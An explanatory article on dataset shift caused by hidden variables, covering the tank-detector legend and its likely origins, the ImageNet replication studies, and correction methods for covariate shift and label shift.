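# Dataset shift caused by hidden variables: why predictors fail when training and test distributions differ

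## The assumption that training and test data share a distribution

Dataset shift is a mismatch between the data that trained a predictor and the data on which people later use it. Supervised machine learning fits a function to labelled examples and then applies that function to new inputs whose labels nobody knows yet. The theory behind this step mostly assumes that old and new examples come from one and the same probability distribution. In practice they often don't, and a frequent culprit is some factor that nobody wrote down while collecting the data, such as the weather. (A much-repeated story about a tank detector turns on exactly that.)

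Take a camera on a car, with software that must decide whether a pedestrian stands in the frame. Write X for the input, here the image, and Y for the label, here 1 if there is a pedestrian and 0 if there isn't. The joint distribution P(X,Y) assigns a probability to every pairing of an image with a label. It splits into factors in either of two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

In the left-hand factorisation, P(X) describes how often each kind of image appears, and P(Y|X) is the probability that a particular image contains a pedestrian. In the other, P(Y) is the share of images that contain a pedestrian, and P(X|Y) describes what images with and without one look like. Both factorisations hold for any distribution. They become useful when the distribution changes, because the change may affect one factor but not the other. A change in P(X) alone is called covariate shift, and a change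 in P(Y) alone is called label shift.

### Risk, and what a held-out set measures

Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, build the standard theory on a loss function, which puts a number on the cost of predicting one label when another is true. The risk of a predictor f is its expected loss over the whole population:

R_P[f] = E_P[loss(f(X), Y)]

Suppose we knew P completely. The prediction for one image doesn't constrain the prediction for another, so we can minimise the expected loss separately at each x. If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, the best prediction at x is the label with the higher probability P(Y=y|X=x). If missing a pedestrian is worse, the threshold changes, but the decision still depends on the distribution only through P(Y|X=x). So a change in P(Y|X) can change the best predictor.

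Nobody does know P, of course. What engineers have is a sample S of n labelled examples, on which they can compute the empirical risk:

R_S[f] = (1/n) Σ_i loss(f(x_i), y_i)

Training usually means searching a family of functions for one with low empirical risk. Hardt and Recht use the identity R_P[f] = R_S[f] + (R_P[f] − R_S[f]) to split true risk into empirical risk and the generalization gap. According to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), statistical learning theory aims to identify the conditions under which empirical error is a good indication of true risk. These usually include the i.i.d. assumption that every example is drawn independently from the same distribution.

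Engineers check the gap with a held-out set. They set aside part of the labelled data, train on the rest, and measure the loss on the part they set aside. If the held-out set is large, this gives a tight estimate of the risk under P.

In use, the predictor meets a target distribution Q that differs from P, the source distribution that supplied the training data. For the camera, the source might be frames from one dry summer and the target everything the car films the next winter. The quantity that matters in use is the expected loss under Q, R_Q[f] = E_Q[loss(f(X), Y)]. A random split of the summer frames contains no draws from Q, so snow is missing from the held-out frames as well as the training frames. Hardt and Recht write that there is no reason to expect a model to perform well on a population that differs significantly from the training data. Estimating R_Q[f] from a held-out score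 requires an assumption about how P and Q are related.

A better test holds out a whole environment, meaning one set of circumstances under which people collected data, such as one of the cities where the car drove. Holding out a city shows the effect of that change of circumstances, though not of others. According to *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2025), the central assumption of much work in this area is that each environment has its own spurious correlations, which are links between features and labels that need not hold elsewhere. Under that assumption, a model should learn during training to rely on the relationships that hold in every environment.

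### Telling shift from overfitting and chance

The formal definition is short. Dataset shift occurs when

P(X,Y) ≠ Q(X,Y)

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) proposed this definition of dataset shift in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, after finding the same idea under names such as "concept drift", "changing environments" and "fracture points". They took the term from *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a book edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009). The definition is very broad. Hardly any two real datasets have exactly the same distribution, so an engineer can't tell from the inequality alone whether to worry.

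Dataset shift, a difference between the training distribution P and the test distribution Q, is distinct from two other causes of a disappointing score. Overfitting occurs when a predictor learns chance patterns in its training sample and does badly on new data from P. Sampling noise occurs when the test set happens to contain unusually hard or easy examples. More data from P reduces both problems but not the difference between P and Q.

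One experiment pulled these causes apart. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test sets of two much-used image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original recipes as closely as they could. Existing classifiers lost 3 to 15 percentage points of accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet images. With S for the old test set, S′ for the new one, and L for the error rate, the difference splits as follows:

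L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_P) + (L_P − L_Q) + (L_Q − L_S′)

L_S − L_P measures overfitting to the old test set, which researchers had reused for years while tuning their models. L_P − L_Q is the effect of the shift. L_Q − L_S′ is sampling noise, which for 10,000 new ImageNet images is about one percentage point either way at 95% confidence, far too little to explain the drop. Overfitting is also a poor explanation, because later models had been tuned more on the same images and so should have lost the most accuracy. Instead, the ranking of models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old ImageNet test set corresponded to a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one (1.7 for CIFAR-10). The shift is therefore most likely the main cause, even though the new datasets were carefully built to match the old ones.

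*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced much of the ImageNet drop to selection frequency, the share of human annotators who agree that an image matches its label. Recht and colleagues had matched new images to old ones on this measure, but they had estimated it from only about ten annotators per image. The pool of new candidates probably contained more doubtful images, so high scores in that pool were more often due to chance. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 annotators about each image, selection frequency averaged 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. After they corrected for this difference, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. By their estimate, roughly two thirds of the drop came from a variable that the classifiers never received and that Recht and colleagues had measured noisily.

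### A variable outside the data

Such a factor is a hidden variable, U. It affects the input, the label or both, and the predictor does not receive it. In the opening chapter of the book that Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues edited, Amos Storkey brings it into the joint distribution by summing it out. If U takes separate values such as clear, rain and fog, this gives a mixture:

P(x,y) = Σ_u P(u) P(x,y|u)

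Each kind of weather has its own distribution of images and labels, P(x,y|u), and the weight P(u) is the share of frames filmed in that weather. Dividing through by P(x) gives the quantity that a predictor tries to learn:

P(y|x) = Σ_u P(u|x) P(y|x,u), where P(u|x) is proportional to P(u) P(x|u)

A predictor fitted to X and Y alone estimates the left-hand side. In effect, it averages the answers that would be right in each kind of weather, weighted by how probable that weather is given the image. Those weights depend on how often each kind of weather occurred in the source data.

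Suppose the detector examines a patch of the frame that is too small to show whether there is fog, and the patch contains a blurred upright smudge. In clear air, a pedestrian at that distance would look sharp, so the smudge is probably dirt on the lens. In fog, a pedestrian would look like a smudge. A predictor trained where fog is very rare will learn that smudges are nearly always dirt, which is correct there. If the car moves to a foggy coast, dirt, fog and people look the same as before, but fog is more common, so the best prediction for an identical patch may change from dirt to pedestrian.

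*Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) derives the correction for this case, called a latent shift, in which P(U) changes but the distribution of everything else given U stays the same. The correction multiplies each term of the sum by Q(u)/P(u), then rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to one. The paper also shows that P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) can both change when P(U) does, so the usual methods, which hold one of them fixed, can remain wrong however much source data they get.

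Reweighting has no effect, however, if the weather adds nothing about the label once the image is known, because every P(y|x,u) in the sum is then equal. It also has little effect if the image reveals the weather, because one weight is then close to 1 and the rest are close to 0. Storkey makes this second point about data sources whose inputs do not overlap. An image filled with thick fog reveals the weather in this way, and a flexible enough detector could learn a separate rule for such images if the training set contains enough of them. The hard cases are images that only partly reveal the weather.

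Both the weights P(u) and the conditional distribution P(x,y|u) can change between training and test. *Feature salience* (2026) gives the example of a photographer whose pictures in a training set mostly show dogs, so signs of the photographer become a shortcut to the label. The shortcut fails if the test data contains none of the photographer's pictures, which is a change in P(u). It also fails if the photographer starts taking as many pictures of cats as of dogs, which changes P(x,y|u). There may also be more than one test distribution Q. *When Environments Shift* (2026) treats deployment as a family of distributions, one for each setting of underlying factors that may not be directly observable.

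### Representations and independence

Most remedies for shift act on a model's internal features. A neural network first computes a list of numbers from the input, called the representation Φ(X), and then predicts from that list. For the detector, one entry of Φ(X) might respond to leg-like vertical edges and another to overall brightness. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) assumes that a representation is the sum of an invariant part, which predicts the label, and a spurious part, which tracks a confounder (a variable linked to both input and label). This assumption is convenient, but a trained network's representation may not divide so cleanly.

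Statistical independence gives a way to state what "tracks" means. Two quantities are independent when learning one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged:

P(Φ(X), U) = P(Φ(X)) P(U)

If the detector's features were independent of the weather, seeing them would not improve a guess about rain based only on how often it rains. This independence can be required across all frames or only among frames with the same label. The two requirements differ whenever weather and label are linked. If fewer people walk in the rain, for example, a feature that recognises pedestrians also carries some information about rain.

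### Never recorded, or missing only in use

A car maker may log the weather for every training frame but ship a detector that receives only the image, so U is available in training and missing in use. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues point to the same situation with sensitive demographic categories, which an institution may collect for training and lack at deployment. Having U in training makes the problem much easier, because engineers can measure accuracy separately in each kind of weather, discourage the model from using features that reveal the weather, or estimate P(y|x,u) directly and reweight. *eX2L* addresses this setting, with confounders labelled in the training set. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) lists what can still go wrong when a confounder is known, including noise in its measurement and a change in how it affects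 the label.

If nobody logged the weather, none of those steps can be taken directly. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) discusses the equivalent problem for text, where the missing variable may be some attribute of the people who wrote or labelled it. Information that any human reader can see in the text can also be lost when the model turns the text into numbers, just as a thin haze visible in a full-resolution camera frame can vanish when software shrinks the image. An engineer who corrects for shift using only this numerical representation assumes that nothing outside it differs systematically between source and target. If that is false, Lin and colleagues warn, the estimate of target performance can be too optimistic.

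*Age Predictors* goes further and calls generalization to a new distribution fundamentally infeasible when confounders are unknown. That seems right without further assumptions, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues say much the same about shift in general. But they also prove that one can sometimes recover the best target predictor without observing U. This requires unlabelled inputs from the target and additional variables recorded in the source data, including a proxy (W) that carries noisy information about U. In the car example, W might be a thermometer reading stored with each frame. How much the result helps there depends on whether anyone kept the readings and how much they reveal about the fog.

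## The tank detector said to have learned the weather, 1960s to 1990s

The best-known illustration of a hidden variable is a story about a neural network trained to detect tanks. *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992) sets it in the early days of the perceptron, a simple neural network of the late 1950s. The American army wants to recognise tanks partly hidden behind trees. Researchers photograph a wood without tanks, then the same wood with tanks, and train a network to tell the two sets apart. The network succeeds, even on photographs kept back from training. To make sure, the researchers take more pictures in the same wood, and the network fails completely. Eventually someone notices that the pictures without tanks were taken on a cloudy day and those with tanks on a sunny one, so the network had learned to detect shadows.

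The hidden variable is the weather. Sunshine and tanks were correlated in the held-out photographs but not in the later ones. Dreyfus and Dreyfus drew the more philosophical lesson that a network must resemble the human brain in architecture, and even in socialization, to generalise as people do.

They also called the story a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus retold it the same year in his book *What Computers Still Can't Do*, in nearly the same words but without the word "legend". Jeff Kaufman noticed this while looking for the story's origin for *Detecting Tanks* (2015). Neither version of the story cites a source.

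### More than twenty versions

The writer Gwern Branwen, who spent years on the same search, collected more than twenty versions of the story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. They disagree on nearly every detail. The tanks are in sunshine in the Dreyfus version and under cloud in *Neural Network Follies* (Fraser, 1998). Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, said the cause was two rolls of film that had been developed differently, rather than the weather, and that the researchers found out within hours. In Blay Whitby's version, the network learned the angle of the shadows, because the army used the range in the morning and the photographer returned after lunch to photograph the empty scenes. Gordon Rugg's version has NATO tanks in Arizona and Warsaw Pact tanks on a grey steppe, and the network fails at a demonstration for the military. One of Branwen's correspondents heard a version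 about pigeons in 1984, and a university lecture sets the story in the 1991 Gulf War.

The versions describe different errors. In some, as Branwen points out, the network fails on photographs held out from the original collection, which would be overfitting. In others, it classifies those photographs correctly but fails on pictures from another day or place, which is dataset shift.

Citations, where a teller gives any, lead back to Dreyfus or some other recent retelling and stop. Fernando Pereira asked on a mailing list in 1994 whether anyone knew if it had really happened, and more than twenty years later Kaufman could still find nobody who claimed to have been there. (The story has nonetheless acquired an official-looking record. The AI Incident Database has an entry headed "Image Classification of Battle Tanks", and one of the reports under it is Branwen's own page calling the affair an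 urban legend.)

### The tank recogniser at Philco

There was a real project, though. In *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis*, Kanal and Randall (1964) described a system they had built at the electronics company Philco to find targets in aerial photographs. Nilsson (2010), in his history of artificial intelligence, explains how it worked. The film came from a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft that had flown over army tank manoeuvres at Fort Drum, New York. The apparatus scanned a small section of the photograph, enhanced the edges and turned the result into a grid of ones and zeros, 32 by 32 in the later systems. It divided the grid into 24 overlapping blocks of 8 by 8. For each block, the engineers used 50 images with tanks and 50 without to compute the linear boundary, in effect a weighted sum with a threshold, that best separated the two groups. The result for each block counted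 as a vote on whether that block contained part of a tank.

They tested the system on another 50 images of each kind. Every tank image received at least 11 votes out of 24 and every empty one at most 7, so any threshold between those values classified every test image correctly. On almost half the test images, all 24 blocks were right. Nilsson remarks that the task was fairly easy because the tanks were already isolated and in a standard position.

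The numbers of images match several versions of the legend, but Branwen found no mention of a failure in the paper or in the recollections that Kanal published in 1991. Kanal instead remembered that the system worked well enough for the sponsoring army agency to classify the final reports. The agency then moved the promised funding to a group working on optical filters. Kaufman had originally treated the earliest tellers' doubts as evidence against the story, because he assumed the event could have been at most ten years old when they told it. He withdrew that argument in 2017, after a reader pointed him to Kanal and Randall and he saw how early such work had begun.

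Could the Philco system have been measuring brightness without anyone noticing? Branwen doubts that it was able to, because of the edge enhancement. An early report from the project says that the filter, called a Laplacian, removes the absolute brightness scale. A filter of this type compares each point with its neighbours:

filtered value = x − (average of neighbouring values)

If a brighter day adds the same amount b to every point, subtracting the average from x cancels b. This is a good argument that the detector did not learn average brightness, but a weaker one that it did not learn other traces of the weather, such as shadows, whose edges are sharper in sunshine. The test scores can't show whether it learned the weather if the test images came from the same manoeuvres as the training images. Still, it seems unlikely that the photographs included an overcast set. Branwen thinks that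 they were taken in similar lighting and that the aircraft flew below any clouds. Nilsson's mention of a U-2 suggests a much greater height, but a camera above a solid cloud layer would not have recorded the ground.

### A question from the audience

The most likely source of the legend is a remark by Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist whose company in Los Angeles worked on image processing in the early 1960s. In 2013 he wrote to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had retold the story in essays on AI risk, and said that it came from him. About half a century earlier, he had attended a meeting in Los Angeles where someone presented a "random net" that could detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin said that the picture with tanks had obviously been made on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy day, so the network might only have learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones.

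Branwen observes that Fredkin doesn't claim anyone ever confirmed this, and proposes that the speaker came from the Philco group. On this account, people repeated a clever objection until it was taken for a finding, the army's secrecy kept the engineers from publishing anything that would have corrected it, and later tellers invented details such as how the army found out. According to Nilsson's notes, Kanal and Randall presented a paper on target detection at a convention in Los Angeles in August 1964. This agrees with Fredkin's place and roughly with his date, although neither Nilsson nor Branwen makes the connection.

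The identification is uncertain. "Random net" is an odd description of a system whose weights came from statistical estimates. Branwen argues that any rival project would have left reports behind. But Nilsson says that several other companies, including Douglas, Lockheed and General Dynamics, had large aerial reconnaissance programmes, and that even Philco's detailed reports are hard to obtain. The story as people tell it is very probably false, and the evidence for its origin is one man's memory and a plausible guess.

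In 2016, Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. They wanted to see whether people could spot the fault with the help of an explanation tool. Within a year, Branwen notes, a blogger was describing the classifier as a network that had gone wrong by accident.

### Why brightness wins in training

The mechanism in the story is sound, whatever happened in the 1960s, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that half the images in a collection show tanks, and that 95% of the tank images and 5% of the others are cloudy. (This follows Fraser's version, with the tanks under cloud.) The detector does not receive the weather as an input, but brightness reveals it exactly, since cloudy images are dark and sunny ones bright. The detector can also compute a shape feature, which outputs "tank" or "no tank" and is right 80%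 of the time in any weather.

The strength of each clue is its likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more often it occurs among tank images than among the rest:

P(dark | tank) / P(dark | no tank) = 0.95 / 0.05 = 19

P(shape reports tank | tank) / P(shape reports tank | no tank) = 0.80 / 0.20 = 4

A bright image has the ratio 1/19, and a report of "no tank" has 1/4. Because the shape feature errs equally often in all weather, we can multiply the two ratios. Tanks appear in half the images, so the odds before looking are 1 to 1, and the product is the odds of a tank.

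| Brightness | Shape feature reports | Odds of a tank | Probability of a tank | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | Tank | 19 × 4 = 76 | 98.7% | Tank |
| Dark | No tank | 19 ÷ 4 = 4.75 | 82.6% | Tank |
| Bright | Tank | 4 ÷ 19 ≈ 0.21 | 17.4% | No tank |
| Bright | No tank | 1 ÷ 76 ≈ 0.013 | 1.3% | No tank |

In every row the best guess follows brightness. Shape changes how confident the detector should be, but it shifts the odds by a factor of only 4, while brightness shifts them by a factor of 19. The best rule for the training images is therefore "dark means tank", which is right for 95% of them and, apart from sampling noise, for 95% of held-out photographs from the same collection.

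Now let the link between weather and tanks change, while everything else stays as it was.

| Cloudy share of tank images / of other images | Brightness alone | Shape alone | Best rule for that collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% / 5%, as in training | 95% | 80% | Dark means tank (95%) |
| 50% / 50%, no link | 50% | 80% | Follow the shape (80%) |
| 5% / 95%, link reversed | 5% | 80% | Bright means tank (95%) |

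With no link, the detector does no better than chance, as in many versions of the story. With the link reversed, it is wrong 19 times out of 20. An engineer who checked only simple totals would see nothing unusual, because half the images are dark and half contain tanks in all three collections. But the two clues agree in 77% of the training images, compared with 50% when there is no link and 23% when the link is reversed. Anyone with both clues could measure this agreement on new images without labels.

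However, relying on shape lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points for as long as the training conditions last, and brightness remains the better single clue in any collection where more than 80% of the images fit the old pattern. Requiring the features to be independent of the weather could force the detector to use shape despite the lower accuracy.

The legend describes a more extreme case than these numbers do. If every tank image has one kind of weather and every empty image the other, the likelihood ratio of brightness is infinite, and the labels fit "cloudy" exactly as well as "tank". Dreyfus and Dreyfus had a point when they wrote that one could equally well say the network had been using a different definition all along.

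### A deliberate reconstruction

The company Aligned AI later recreated the legend deliberately. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman collected images of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days. They quote Fraser's account at length, although it has the weather the other way round. They used the images to fine-tune a version of CLIP, a vision model already trained on a very large number of images paired with text. They then ranked 30 of the training images by the model's certainty that each showed a tank, and the ranking separated the tanks from the forests perfectly.

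Leask and colleagues then drew 30 random images from a set in which brightness and tanks were less closely linked, and ordered them in the same way. The images with and without tanks no longer separated cleanly, and at the "tank" end more images lacked a tank than contained one. They conclude that the model had learned to rely on brightness.

The Aligned AI team also tried to fix the problem. Their software searched for a second feature that explained the training labels equally well, then picked out the unlabelled images on which the two explanations disagreed most. They say two such images were enough for a person to see which explanation was about tanks, and the classifier built on that explanation sorted the new images correctly. The method uses the disagreement between clues shown in the worked example. It is difficult to judge how well it works in general because, when a reader asked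 for technical details, the team referred to earlier posts and a forthcoming paper.

The experiment bears on Branwen's argument that the networks of 2017 were much less likely to rely on average brightness. Engineers usually standardise pixel values and add artificially brightened and darkened copies of the training images. Convolutional networks, the usual type for images at the time, are built to detect edges and small patterns. Most also start from a network already trained on a million varied photographs, and Branwen expected that further training would not easily erase what it had learned. CLIP had extensive prior training of this kind, and the reconstruction suggests that such training isn't sufficient protection when the new data contain a perfect shortcut.

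Leask and colleagues give no accuracy figures or dataset size, and 30 images are few. They don't say whether they varied the brightness of the training images, the most direct precaution against this fault. They infer the role of brightness from looking at the ordered pictures, but pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark ones may also differ in other ways, such as the amount of sky. Darkening a photograph of a tank and running the model again would have tested the role of brightness properly. Because they chose the images to produce the failure, the result doesn't show how often it happens by accident.

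### How common is it?

Branwen thinks the legend exaggerates the danger and would rather people stopped telling it. Dataset bias is real, Branwen argues, but it seldom makes a system useless, and if it often did, people would have better examples than a fifty-year-old fiction. One piece of evidence is a 2011 experiment by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros, in which a car classifier trained on ImageNet fell from 57% to 36% on cars from another image collection, PASCAL, a serious but not total loss. Branwen adds that the errors a system makes in use become new training examples that help correct it, and worries more about systems that successfully pursue a badly chosen goal.

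The self-correction depends on someone noticing the errors and supplying the right labels, which is doubtful when a pedestrian detector misses a person in fog. Researchers have since measured how much worse such detectors perform in bad weather, so the argument no longer has to rest on anecdotes. Branwen's own list of real cases also gives reason for concern. In a competition to identify fish, the first models learned to recognise the boat each photograph came from. A network for reading X-rays used annotations on the image to identify the hospital, which was informative because hospitals specialise in different injuries.

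Branwen says that ordinary held-out data exposed most of these cases. In the case most like the tank story, the score did little to reveal the problem. Thomas Dietterich's group wanted to classify 54 kinds of insect, and student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol one box, and therefore one kind, at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol in patterns that varied from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a map of the pixels that most influenced its answers showed that it relied on the bubbles instead of the insects.

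Dietterich's advice was to "always randomize even if you don't know what you are controlling for". In the tank example, that means tossing a coin each day to decide whether to photograph the wood with or without tanks. Over enough days, cloud becomes equally common in both sets, the likelihood ratio of brightness falls from 19 to about 1, and shape becomes the best remaining clue. Randomizing works even for variables that nobody has thought of, which no later correction can guarantee, but it requires control over how the data come about, and a car maker, for example, can't control who walks in the rain.

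## Classifying shifts by what changes, 2000 to 2012

Without randomization, correcting for shift requires assuming that some part of the distribution stayed the same. Between 2000 and 2012, researchers classified shifts largely by which part that was. The formula for correcting the predictor depends on whether P(Y|X) or P(X|Y) is the same in source and target. A change in how often fog occurs can alter both, and researchers in this period had several names for that case but few ways to correct for it.

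### Covariate shift and importance weighting

Statisticians call an input variable a covariate. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, studied what to do when P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not. The correction starts from the risk under the target distribution, in which P(y|x) can stand in for Q(y|x) because the two are equal:

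R_Q[f] = Σ_{x,y} Q(x) P(y|x) loss(f(x), y)

= Σ_{x,y} P(x) P(y|x) · [Q(x)/P(x)] · loss(f(x), y)

= E_P[w(X) loss(f(X), Y)], where w(x) = Q(x)/P(x)

The last line is an average over the source, so we can estimate it from labelled source examples. An input twice as common in the target as in the source gets an importance weight of 2, and one that never occurs in the target gets a weight of 0. Computing these weights requires inputs from the target but not their labels.

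Weighting helps when the model is too simple. Suppose y = x², the source contains the inputs 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and the target contains only 1 and 2, also equally often. The straight line with the smallest squared error on the source is y = 2x − 1/3, which is 0.67 too high at x = 1 and 0.33 too low at x = 2. With weights of 0, 1.5 and 1.5 on the three inputs, the best line becomes y = 3x − 2. This line is correct at both target inputs and wrong by 2 at x = 0, which the target does not contain.

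A model that can express the true relationship needs no such help. If the engineer had fitted a parabola, the result would have been y = x² with or without weights. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short proof for models that output probabilities. Let θ* be the true parameters and θ any others. At each input x,

E[log p_θ*(Y|x)] − E[log p_θ(Y|x)] = KL(p_θ*(·|x) ‖ p_θ(·|x)) ≥ 0

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and is never negative. So θ* does at least as well as θ at every x, and therefore under every P(X). Shimodaira showed that with unlimited data, the full weight Q(x)/P(x) is optimal for an incorrect model and equal weights are optimal for a correct one. With a moderate sample, the best choice lies between the two, and Shimodaira selects it using an estimate of the expected loss.

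Storkey also argued, in his chapter of the 2009 book on dataset shift, that a correct model of P(Y|X) needs no correction when only the distribution of X changes. His example is predicting a person's risk of lung cancer in five years from their recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how much people smoke overall, but the risk for someone whose own habits stay the same doesn't change (leaving passive smoking aside). In his view, weighting only saves computation, by letting a simple model fit one region well, as the straight line did above, in place of a richer model that would fit everywhere.

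The same book ends with conflicting comments that several contributors wrote without seeing one another's. Masashi Sugiyama answers that someone has to choose the model's complexity. That means estimating the target error of candidates that are too simple, for which ordinary cross-validation (repeated testing on held-out portions of the source data) is heavily biased. Arthur Gretton reports that with plenty of data and careful cross-validation, weighting made fairly little difference and did not always help. Shimodaira accepts that a richer model would remove the problem but finds good ones hard to get.

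Shai Ben-David goes further and calls the assumption practically vacuous on its own. Because the same input rarely appears in both source and target, a source in which every label is 1 and a target in which every label is 0 can share a single P(Y|X), yet nothing learned from one transfers to the other. The assumption is informative only when combined with a limit on how labels may vary with x, for instance that a linear function approximates them well. This seems the most serious of the objections for camera images, since no two frames are identical.

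### Where the weights come from

In practice, Q(x)/P(x) is also unknown. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues call it naive to estimate the two densities separately and then divide, and instead estimate the ratio directly in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2007). For images, which have many pixel values, either density is very hard to estimate, and a small error in the denominator can make the ratio badly wrong. Kellis's lecture slides on machine learning for healthcare, *Dataset Shift*, describe an alternative in which a classifier learns to tell source inputs from target inputs. If it trains on equal numbers of both and its probabilities are accurate, its odds in favour of "target" at x equal Q(x)/P(x).

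This problem is easier for lenders, who learn whether an applicant repays only if they approve the loan but keep the application forms of everyone they reject. Moreno-Torres and colleagues explain that a lender can therefore model the probability of approval given the form and weight each approved case by the inverse of that probability. This works if approval doesn't depend on anything outside the form that is relevant to repayment. It fails for kinds of applicant whom the lender never approves, because their probability of approval is zero.

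Kellis gives the same warning in general terms: if source and target don't overlap, the task is usually impossible even with infinite data. Where they do overlap, the weights can still make the result erratic. Suppose that every image reveals whether there is fog, and that foggy images rise from 5% of the source to 50% of the target. Each foggy image then gets a weight of 10 and each clear one a weight of 0.53. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of examples is

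(Σ_i w_i)² / Σ_i w_i²

which gives about 190 for 1,000 source images. The 50 or so foggy ones carry half the total weight, and a single mislabelled image among them counts as much as 19 clear ones.

The weights can also help evaluate a model trained without them. Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe importance-weighted cross-validation, which multiplies the loss on each held-out source example by Q(x)/P(x). Under covariate shift, the resulting score is a nearly unbiased estimate of the risk in the target.

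### Label shift and new class proportions

The assumption that P(Y|X) stays fixed can fail during an epidemic. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, point out that a cough is normally weak evidence of pneumonia but may become much stronger evidence during an outbreak. The distribution of symptoms among people with the disease, P(X|Y), may well stay the same. This kind of change is label shift, which Storkey called prior probability shift.

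Bayes' rule supplies the correction. Q(y|x) is proportional to P(x|y) Q(y), and at a given x, P(x|y) is proportional to P(y|x)/P(y). Hence

Q(y|x) ∝ P(y|x) · Q(y)/P(y)

An engineer can adapt the predictor without retraining it by multiplying each predicted probability by the ratio of the new class proportion to the old one, then rescaling the results so they add up to one. The difficulty is finding the new class proportions, Q(y), when the target examples have no labels.

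Lipton and colleagues find it from the predictor's own errors. They imagine a pneumonia detector trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. For months it flags about 0.1% of patients, and then in January it flags 5%. Under label shift its hit rate a and its false-alarm rate b are the same as before, so with q for the new share of patients who have pneumonia,

Q(flag) = a·q + b·(1 − q), and therefore q = (Q(flag) − b) / (a − b)

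If a = 60% and b = 0.04%, invented figures that reproduce the August rate, then q = 4.96/59.96, or about 8.3%. This agrees with Lipton and colleagues' suspicion that the true rate exceeds 5%, because a detector trained when pneumonia was rare will miss doubtful cases. The correction can greatly change an individual patient's estimate, for example from a 2% chance of pneumonia under the August model to about 65%.

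With k classes the same reasoning gives k linear equations:

μ = C w, so w = C⁻¹ μ

Here μ_i is the share of target examples that the predictor assigns to class i, w_j is the ratio Q(j)/P(j), and C is the confusion matrix, whose entry C_ij is the probability in the source that the predictor outputs i and the true label is j. The method requires that label shift holds, every target class appears in the source, and C is invertible. The predictor can be inaccurate or biased, because C records its errors, but a poor predictor makes the estimate noisier. In the two-class formula, sampling errors grow as a − b shrinks, and no estimate is possible if a = b. In the general case, Lipton and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error that falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples and rises as the inverse square of the smallest eigenvalue of C.

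Buck and co-workers used such an estimator in epidemiology in 1966, as Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper. Saerens and co-workers published a different method in 2002, which *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes as maximum likelihood with the predictor's outputs in place of the true probabilities. The method starts from the source proportions, corrects every target prediction with the formula above, and averages the results to get new proportions. It repeats the correction and averaging until the proportions converge. It assumes that the predicted probabilities are correct, whereas the confusion matrix method only requires the predictor to err in the same way on the target as on the source.

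Whether to assume covariate shift or label shift depends on whether X causes Y or Y causes X. Lipton and colleagues credit Schölkopf and co-workers with observing that covariate shift suits predicting effects from causes, and label shift suits predicting causes from effects. Smoking habits help to cause cancer, so P(Y|X) describes a mechanism that stays the same when a smoking ban changes P(X). A disease causes its symptoms, so there the mechanism is P(X|Y). The same is true of a pedestrian and the pattern of pixels in a frame, although the pedestrian isn't the only cause of that pattern.

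### Changes in the measurement or in the mix of sources

Covariate shift and label shift are two of the six types in Storkey's chapter. The last column of this table adds an example of each.

| Storkey's type | What differs between training and use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple covariate shift | P(X) | A smoking ban changes people's habits |
| Prior probability shift | P(Y) | An outbreak makes pneumonia more common |
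| Sample selection bias | An unknown process has rejected some cases | A lender never sees how rejected applicants would have repaid |
| Imbalanced data | The designers have altered the data on purpose | Engineers discard most frames without pedestrians |
| Domain shift | How the inputs are measured | The car gets a new camera |
| Source component shift | The strength of the sources that contribute to the data | Fog becomes more frequent |

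Storkey's chapter opens with practical puzzles, including one about a company that wants to sell the recognition software it has for its own cameras for use on others. This is an example of domain shift. The label depends on an underlying quantity x₀, such as the light that reaches the lens, but the predictor only receives x = f(x₀), and f changes with the camera. If the new camera reports every brightness at half the value the old one did, doubling its readings corrects the input, and the old predictor works again. An engineer could find the factor of two without labels by comparing average brightness across the two cameras. But if the new camera had mostly filmed at dusk, this method would give the wrong factor, because part of the difference in brightness would come from the darker scenes rather than the camera.

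Some changes in measurement have no exact inverse. Kellis gives the example of hospitals moving from ICD-9 to ICD-10 codes for medical diagnoses. Records from before and after the change described the same illnesses with different codes, which do not match one to one. Thick fog is similar because it lowers the contrast of the image until differences between a person and the background vanish, and adjusting the contrast afterward cannot restore details the camera did not record.

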